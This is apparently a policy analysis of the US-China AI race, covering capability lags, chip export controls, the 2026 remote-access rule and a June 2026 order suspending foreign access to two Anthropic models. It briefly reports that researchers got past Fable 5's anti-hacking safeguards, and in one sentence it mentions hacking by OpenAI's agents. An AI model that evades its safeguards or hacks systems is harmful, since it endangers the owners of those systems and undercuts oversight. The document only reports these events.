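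On this account, enough know-how reaches China to halve America's lead, and China's shortage of compute preserves the rest. The estimate of how much copying helps relies on little evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with R1. ChinaTalk suspected that the true benefit was somewhat larger, because Chinese companies also gain from cheaper data, published research and perhaps theft.

Two models in Epoch's data point the same way. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148.4 on the index. Six months earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147.1. Epoch estimated that Grok 4 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train, although it called the figure for Grok 4 speculative. If the estimate is even roughly right, a Chinese company knew how to train a similar model with far less compute than xAI had used, and xAI's location in the United States, close to OpenAI and Anthropic, had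 not given it the most efficient methods.

The country view could be right even if know-how spreads abroad, as long as compute doesn't. But if compute is what separates the countries, the lead lasts only as long as the restrictions on chips, and Chinese companies could catch up quickly once they had enough chips.

### What the public scores leave out

The index covers only models that the public or outside testers can use. ChinaTalk adds about two months to America's estimated lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Keeping models in-house could also hide one American company's lead over another.

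The gap between open-weight and closed models is also a poor measure of the gap between China and the United States. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, up from three in an earlier comparison. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba's strongest model in June 2026 was closed, and OpenAI and Google have published open-weight ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the open-weight gap would grow even if China could still build the same models.

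The four-month figure may also be too low. Epoch gives the average difference as eight index points, which is about seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year. The choice of method can therefore change an estimate by several months, which is more than the gap between some American companies.

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. At 14 points of progress a year, a country seven months behind is about eight points behind. If progress everywhere doubled to 28 points a year, a country still seven months behind would be about 16 points behind. Epoch thought the lag itself might grow too, because companies with more compute can run more copies of their best AI to speed up their own research.

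### Signs that one company was pulling away

By June 2026, America's lead came mainly from two companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (155.1) and Meta's Muse Spark (154.6) were much closer to Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max (153.2), and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta (148.9) was behind several Chinese models.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had both closed in June, the American lead over Alibaba on these scores would have shrunk from about seven months to less than two. The result may have depended on when each company released its models, and Google has since announced Gemini 4 Argon. Still, treating the lead as national works best if many domestic companies stay close to the leader, and in June only one did.

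If one company pulled ahead of its American rivals, the first sign would be that they took longer to match its records. Since late 2024 they have taken one to three months. If that time rose towards the six to eight months that Chinese companies take, as it did with GPT-4, the lead would belong to the company rather than the country. A run of records by one company would not be enough to show this, since OpenAI had such a run in 2025 while Google and xAI stayed close behind.

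If researchers left the leading company and their new employers still couldn't match its models, that would suggest the company's advantage lies in something the researchers couldn't take with them, such as compute or an unreleased AI that does much of the research.

Both signs could come too late if the leader stopped releasing its best models. Training completion dates and scores on the same unpublished tests would be more useful than release dates. Companies could give these to a government agency or an independent tester without revealing how they built the models. The agency or tester could then see a growing gap between the leader and the next American company before customers had used either model.

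## Whether chip export controls can keep the frontier inside one bloc

If compute, more than know-how, keeps Chinese companies six to eight months behind, the American lead depends on how many advanced chips those companies can get. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit that number. These controls require suppliers to get a government licence, which can be refused, before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or customers.

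### Why a licence can ration compute

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the ones on the open market. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on machines from ASML and a handful of American and Japanese companies. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June describes the chips, the machines and the design software as an advantage of the United States and its allies. A country without access to these suppliers would have to build the whole supply chain itself.

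Many of these companies are outside the United States. The United States restricts their exports through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, although neither company is American.

Chip export controls depend on the buyer's country, so they can give a country or bloc a lead but have little effect on which company inside it is ahead.

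The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same TPP.

### Each rule and the gap it left

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that the rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. The rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia began selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections.

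In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and began requiring a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H200's. The rule also covered some weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the rule extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to stop middlemen from passing chips on to China. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), tightened the limits on chip-making machines, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

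The 2023 rule also required a licence to send chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not state whether this covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and rented them to a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

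The December 2024 rules targeted China's ability to make its own chips. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain goods without a licence. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that factories and packaging firms must make on the companies whose chips they produce.

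Then came the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the closest any government has come to drawing a border around a bloc for AI. It sorted the world into three groups of countries:

- The United States and 18 partners could have advanced chips almost without limit.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could have none.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national ceiling, measured in TPP.

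A company in the middle group that passed a security certification could receive more than six times the TPP otherwise available to its whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. Industry and several allied governments had protested. For the next 18 months, Chinese companies could keep renting chips abroad with little risk.

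### Selling the H200 to China

In late 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers. The chip was by then a generation behind Nvidia's best, though its total processing performance was more than three times the 2023 limit. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. It capped a product's sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The US government would also take 25% of the revenue.

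The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance sent edits and comments on the American draft of the conditions through Nvidia, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026).

Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to documents that a House committee released and Goel reported on in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The department approved 150,000 for Tencent, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company a year earlier. It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted.

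Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre business. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed. This was partly because Beijing did not allow the purchases until the quarter before. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved.

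If all 879,000 chips had reached China, they would have provided about three-quarters as much compute as Chinese companies were renting abroad for advanced AI in November 2026. One part of the government was licensing these chips while another was about to restrict the rentals.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Its stated aim is to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) set out the main provisions:

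- **Data centres.** A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips.
- **Five more countries.** Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the customer is. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.
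- **Ninety days.** Data centres that already exceed the threshold must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, which is by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting one training run across connected sites. If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a violation. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can clear designs by Chinese companies without a licence, and formally cancels the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

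BIS will consider each application separately, using criteria it has not published, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts data centres that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products and content without generating anything new. It also does not cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that a Chinese company could, for now, still rent chips in Virginia.

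Law firms' notes to clients differ on whose chip access is counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds up the access of all the restricted companies at a site, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that one such company receives. If ten Chinese companies each rented 500 chips from the same data centre, a licence would be required under the first reading but might not be under the second. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

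The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it. BIS now also says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice.

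### What 12 million TPP can train

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a figure of about 750, and ChinaTalk gives 760 for the H100, an older chip with the same TPP. Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the threshold at only 330 "advanced" Nvidia chips. The higher and lower figures could both be right if the lower one refers to Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000 and would reach the threshold at 333 chips.

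Together, the 758 H200s could do at most 7.5 × 10^17 sixteen-bit operations a second (12 million trillion divided by 16), or 5.8 × 10^24 over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Chips never reach the maximum in practice because they spend much of a training run waiting for data. At 35% of the maximum, a 90-day run performs about 2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, some 250 times as many.

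The table shows how long the same 758 chips would need to train three models. The Kimi K2.5 figure comes from Epoch's estimate that Grok 4 took nearly 90 times as much compute, and the GPT-4 figure is Belfield's.

| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Time on 758 H200s at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 6 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 2.4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 60 years |

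These inputs are rough. The 35% is an assumption, and a well-run cluster might do better. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek has done, would double the number of operations the chips could perform. Epoch calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative. But even if a company used 8-bit numbers and achieved 70% of the maximum, training Grok 4 would still take about 60 times as much compute as the company could get in 90 days.

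A company that stays under the threshold therefore cannot train a model with as much compute as the American leaders use. It could still train something like Kimi K2.5, if it already knew how and did its experiments elsewhere. The rule limits how much computing power a company may rent at once, but not for how long. This gap matters less in a fast takeoff, when a model that takes eight months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

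### How chips still reach Chinese companies

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals. The Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him within weeks, after pressure from Trump.

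The case has raised doubts about both Nvidia and the enforcement of export controls. bdnews24 (2026) describes the November rule as an attempt to show that the Commerce Department was cracking down, after reports that the department had ignored smuggling. Lawmakers want to know whether Nvidia intervened in an investigation. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it.

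Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, may have been another route. ChinaTalk cites a New York Times investigation that found Aivres had shipped more than $5 billion of American technology.

Smuggling is hard to measure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, forecast before the new rule that 7% of China's advanced compute would come from smuggled chips by the end of 2027. Nearly a third would come from renting compute abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On these figures, legal or semi-legal renting would have given China far more compute than smuggling.

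There is also indirect evidence in the models themselves. ChinaTalk reports that an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The United States has never licensed Blackwell chips for China, so the companies must have rented or smuggled them.

Rented chips should be easier to police than smuggled ones, because a large data centre is difficult to hide. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*, Nvidia cut off about half its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators that most of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

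### How much time the controls buy

In ChinaTalk's model, remote access makes up about a fifth of all Chinese compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that remote access made up more than a third of all Chinese compute, which shows how uncertain such estimates are.

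It measures the rule's value by how many months later Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute than they would without it. Every ten percentage points of the rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat more than half of that compute.

The size of this estimate is plausible. A country that loses a third of its compute must increase the remainder by half to recover, which takes about seven months if its compute doubles every year. ChinaTalk's model gives more than ten months if the rule stops all renting, because it also counts the chips that Chinese companies would have rented later.

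A six-month delay in compute would delay ability by less than six months, though. IFP estimated that a 16-fold advantage in compute would give American companies a lead of about 13 months if nobody copied anything. That advantage is four doublings, so each would add a little over three months if they all count equally. Taking away a third of China's compute would raise the ratio from 16 to 24, a little more than half a doubling. By this rough calculation, the lead in ability would grow by about two months, or one after allowing for distillation. Better training methods and copying would continue to help Chinese companies, whatever happened to their chips.

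Supporters of the controls could reply that chips also limit how many copies of an AI a country can run, whether it built the model or copied it. The threshold of 758 H200s is low enough to cover large clusters that only run models. Even a month or two could matter a great deal if the lead were short and the takeoff fast.

Enforcement is the largest unknown in the model, and the exception for recommender systems is an obvious weak point. The operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes the company to be ByteDance. ByteDance uses a great deal of computing power to recommend videos, so BIS would have to work out whether it was also using the same chips to train language models.

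BIS can be strict when it chooses. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, almost as much compute as the entire rented pool, for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Shortly before the rule came out, officials raised concerns about a reported deal for Oracle to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, and Oracle dropped it.

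### Whether the controls came too late

Each rule closed a route that Chinese companies had already been using. Chips with slower connections were legal for about a year, and renting chips overseas was legal for about three. In *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (R Street Institute, 2026), Mark Dalton describes the next proposal, the Chip Security Act, as another attempt to deal with the unintended consequences of earlier controls. He objects that Congress may pass it as part of the annual defence bill with little debate.

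If the 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a third of the compute Chinese companies can use to train advanced models, they have about 2.4 million more that the November rule does not cover. That is twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, when it was one of the two or three leading AI companies. China's compute is divided among several companies, so none of them could match Anthropic alone, but the Chinese government could if it merged them, as it does in *AI 2027*.

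This does not mean the controls have failed. Anthropic and its American rivals have grown since 2025, and Chinese companies would have far more compute if they could buy chips freely. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* argues that the American lead rests on capital and compute, while China leads in power generation and in the use of AI by government and industry. Without the compute advantage, the race would be much closer. China's existing chips will also become less useful each year as the frontier advances.

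Politics might undo the controls before technology does. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule came out, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China produces most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, and its agreement to keep exporting them expires on 10 January 2027. It has so far kept to the trade truce and extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. Trump could trade the rule away at one of his meetings with Xi Jinping. He could also lose control of the policy, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and many of them want tighter restrictions.

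### Whether the controls build a Chinese chip industry

Huang and Nvidia argued for years that America should sell China its chips, because Chinese companies would come to depend on them. If America refused, those companies would have to buy from Huawei, which would use the revenue and experience to improve its own chips. Controls would then gain America a few months but create a competitor that US export licensing could not restrict.

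GZERO Media replies that Chinese companies already depend on American chips, which is why they smuggle them, and that China is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. Beijing's response to the H200 supports this. When Washington offered the chip, the Chinese government did not let its companies buy it for months, apparently because it wanted them to use domestic ones. A government that turns down chips to protect its own industry would probably subsidise that industry with or without American controls. But Beijing may have learned from the controls not to rely on American suppliers, and we can't test what it would have done over the past four years without them.

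*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of this year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes China's adaptations to the controls as "increasingly durable". These include efforts to combine weaker chips into systems that work as well as a few strong ones.

China's chip output is still small by American standards. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and production has probably grown since, but his department later licensed more than four times that many American chips for China in six months. IFP forecasts that at the end of 2027, renting and smuggling will supply almost 40% of China's advanced compute, and domestic chips and legal imports together will supply the rest.

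The controls on finished chips give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have, but the controls on machines and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Huawei to serve them. Nvidia's argument would be much stronger if the controls covered only finished chips. With both sets of controls in place, the question is how long ASML's machines will remain out of China's reach and how long Chinese firms will take to build their own. The Dutch and Japanese governments matter as much to this as the American one.

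The United States also risks pushing its partners towards Chinese suppliers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule will immediately disrupt some chip designers in friendly countries, including Israel, because they do not qualify for the status that exempts designers in other allied countries. In May 2025 BIS warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law. The warning would deter buyers less if Huawei had enough good chips to export and the buyers had been waiting a year for an American licence.

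## The June 2026 order barring foreigners from two American models

Chip controls limit what companies abroad can build. In June 2026 the US government also barred foreigners from using two models that an American company had already released. The order lasted 18 days and is the only known case of a government restricting access to a released frontier model by nationality.

### From voluntary checks to a compulsory licence

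On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary framework for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. It also set up a multi-agency clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic said the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*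 (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to have a licence to send either model to "any destination worldwide" or release it to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

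Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, though Lutnick had not told it to shut them down for Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government was reacting to a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused.

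Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later reported that several weaker models, including one from China, could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad, because Anthropic had refused some military uses of its models and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

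### When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS notify a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. For Anthropic, Lutnick combined a rule about military intelligence with a 2018 law that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

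The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in California who gives controlled blueprints to a French colleague has therefore exported them to France. The rule counts anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, including a researcher on a work visa.

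A company much less clearly releases a model's technology by letting someone ask it questions. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself.

The Commerce Department could reply that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. The essay suggests that if the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a program an export, the same should hold for giving access to a model.

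Rozenshtein thought the government could plausibly argue that export law covers some of the models' answers. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That argument would support a ban on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also notes that Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, not any kind of answer.

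Combining these arguments gives a different legal position for each group of people the order affected:

| Person | What the person can reach | Licence needed under the order? | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customer in New York | The model's answers | No | No |
| Indian employee of a New York bank, on a work visa | The model's answers | Yes | Disputed |
| French customer in Paris | The model's answers | Yes | Disputed |
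| French researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco | The weights | Yes | Probably |

The order also covered far more countries than its stated reason did. The military intelligence rule applies to users from a fixed list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order required Britons and Canadians to get a licence too. Even the British institute that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards would have needed the US government's permission to continue.

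### A border through the company's own staff

The government's legal case is strongest for the weights, which almost no foreigners can access except the company's own employees. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it would also make it hard for American AI companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

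The harm would grow as AI does more of the research, because foreign researchers would lose the newest model's help while their American colleagues kept it. If Harris and Harris are right about how many researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, a permanent order like this could slow the leader more than its rivals abroad.

An order limited to customers would disrupt research less but would cut the company's income. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it could have kept serving Americans and lost only its foreign customers. But those customers help pay for its computers, and losing them would leave it with less to spend on its next model. Shutting them out keeps the model's benefits in the country and makes distillation harder, but adds little to the leader's ability.

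Even American customers would have trouble keeping foreigners from using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, notes that companies build models into sales software, programming tools and automated agents. An American company would have to find every tool that passes requests to a restricted model, then check which foreign employees and contractors use those tools.

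Legion LegalTech, an American company that sells software to lawyers, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had part of its development team in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, claiming that the order went beyond what export law allows. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had already asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

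The order also did little to keep frontier AI inside the United States. Lutnick's letter covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index that month, so foreign customers could switch to a model about as capable overall. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. To keep the frontier in the country, the government would have had to restrict every American company near it, and all of them would have borne the same costs.

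### How allied governments reacted

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the United States was starting to use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. According to Euronews (2026), European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such measures should not discriminate against partners and called the security concerns "a shared challenge, not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company".

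President Macron of France discussed ways round the ban with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). G7 leaders considered giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. In their joint statement, they promised closer coordination on AI, but the access scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended on 17 June, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

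A trusted partners scheme would extend access from the United States to a bloc of allies, but Washington could still remove a partner whenever it liked. That explains why Leicht concluded from the order that no ally could rely on American frontier AI. The Decoder reported that European experts agreed the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do, since Europe's AI companies have fallen behind and the continent lacks large data centres and power stations.

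### How the order ended

The government relaxed the nationality restriction first. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to a passage of his letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. The government now relied on these organisations to vet their staff, so citizenship no longer decided who could use the model there. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

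He withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lend it technical staff during testing, and set aside computing power for its research. It also promised to report serious ways round its safeguards.

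These commitments go further than the executive order of 2 June, which had left testing before release voluntary. Anthropic still called its participation voluntary and said it was building on nearly two years of joint work, so it might have made some of the promises anyway. But it made them while its two best models were offline, which gave the government a great deal of leverage.

The episode weakens one objection to treating a country as the unit, that a government would be too slow to act. The department was able to take a model off the market worldwide in an evening partly because it skipped the usual consultation. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other agencies and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet the government took another 18 days to agree on terms for bringing the model back, and stopping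 a company is much simpler than directing its research.

### What has happened to the power since

No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion dropped its lawsuit after it regained access to Fable 5 (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). If any company receives a similar order, it and the government could still make the same arguments.

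Four House members from both parties had asked Lutnick on 18 June for the basis of his decision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether he planned to send similar letters to other developers. By early December 2026, no second letter about an AI model had become public. Because BIS sends these letters in confidence, outsiders might not hear of one unless the company disclosed it or its effects were as visible as a worldwide shutdown.

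Anthropic released successors to both models on 1 September. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The government can still act by letter. The November chip rule lets BIS require a licence by informing a supplier that certain chips might end up in a restricted data centre, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The same rule cancelled the Biden-era control on model weights, so officials who wanted to restrict foreign access to another model would have to write a new rule or send another letter.

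Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. In July Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, one of the four members who had written to Lutnick, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They were responding to the hacking by OpenAI's agents, not to the order against Anthropic. A power to switch a model off for everyone would spare companies from checking users' nationality, but it would give Americans no advantage over foreigners.

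## Whether a national project would outpace private laboratories

The June order stopped a company's models in an evening, but a national project would have the harder task of producing better AI sooner than the companies would have on their own. The main reason to expect it to succeed is that it could pool all the chips that American companies now use separately to train their models. That might bring the largest training runs forward by about a year, but merging the companies would also cause delays, and China might merge its own companies in response.

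### What the commission asked for

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024 it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the first of 32 recommendations in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2024 Recommendations* (USCC, 2024). The commissioners approved the whole annual report unanimously (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*).

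The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is much harder to meet and is close to what Bostrom called superintelligence, so it is unclear when the project would be complete.

The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the top priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers fill first. A transformer manufacturer with orders from a DX-rated project and a supermarket chain would have to fill the project's order first.

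The commission did not name a sum, propose merging the companies or suggest a government laboratory. Despite its name, the proposal is closer to the defence contracting that Aschenbrenner expected than to the wartime bomb project. Companies with government contracts and priority orders would remain separate, so such a programme might speed them all up and lengthen the country's lead without changing the gaps between them.

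A year later, USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a different proposal, a single body to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. The body would lengthen the American lead by slowing China down.

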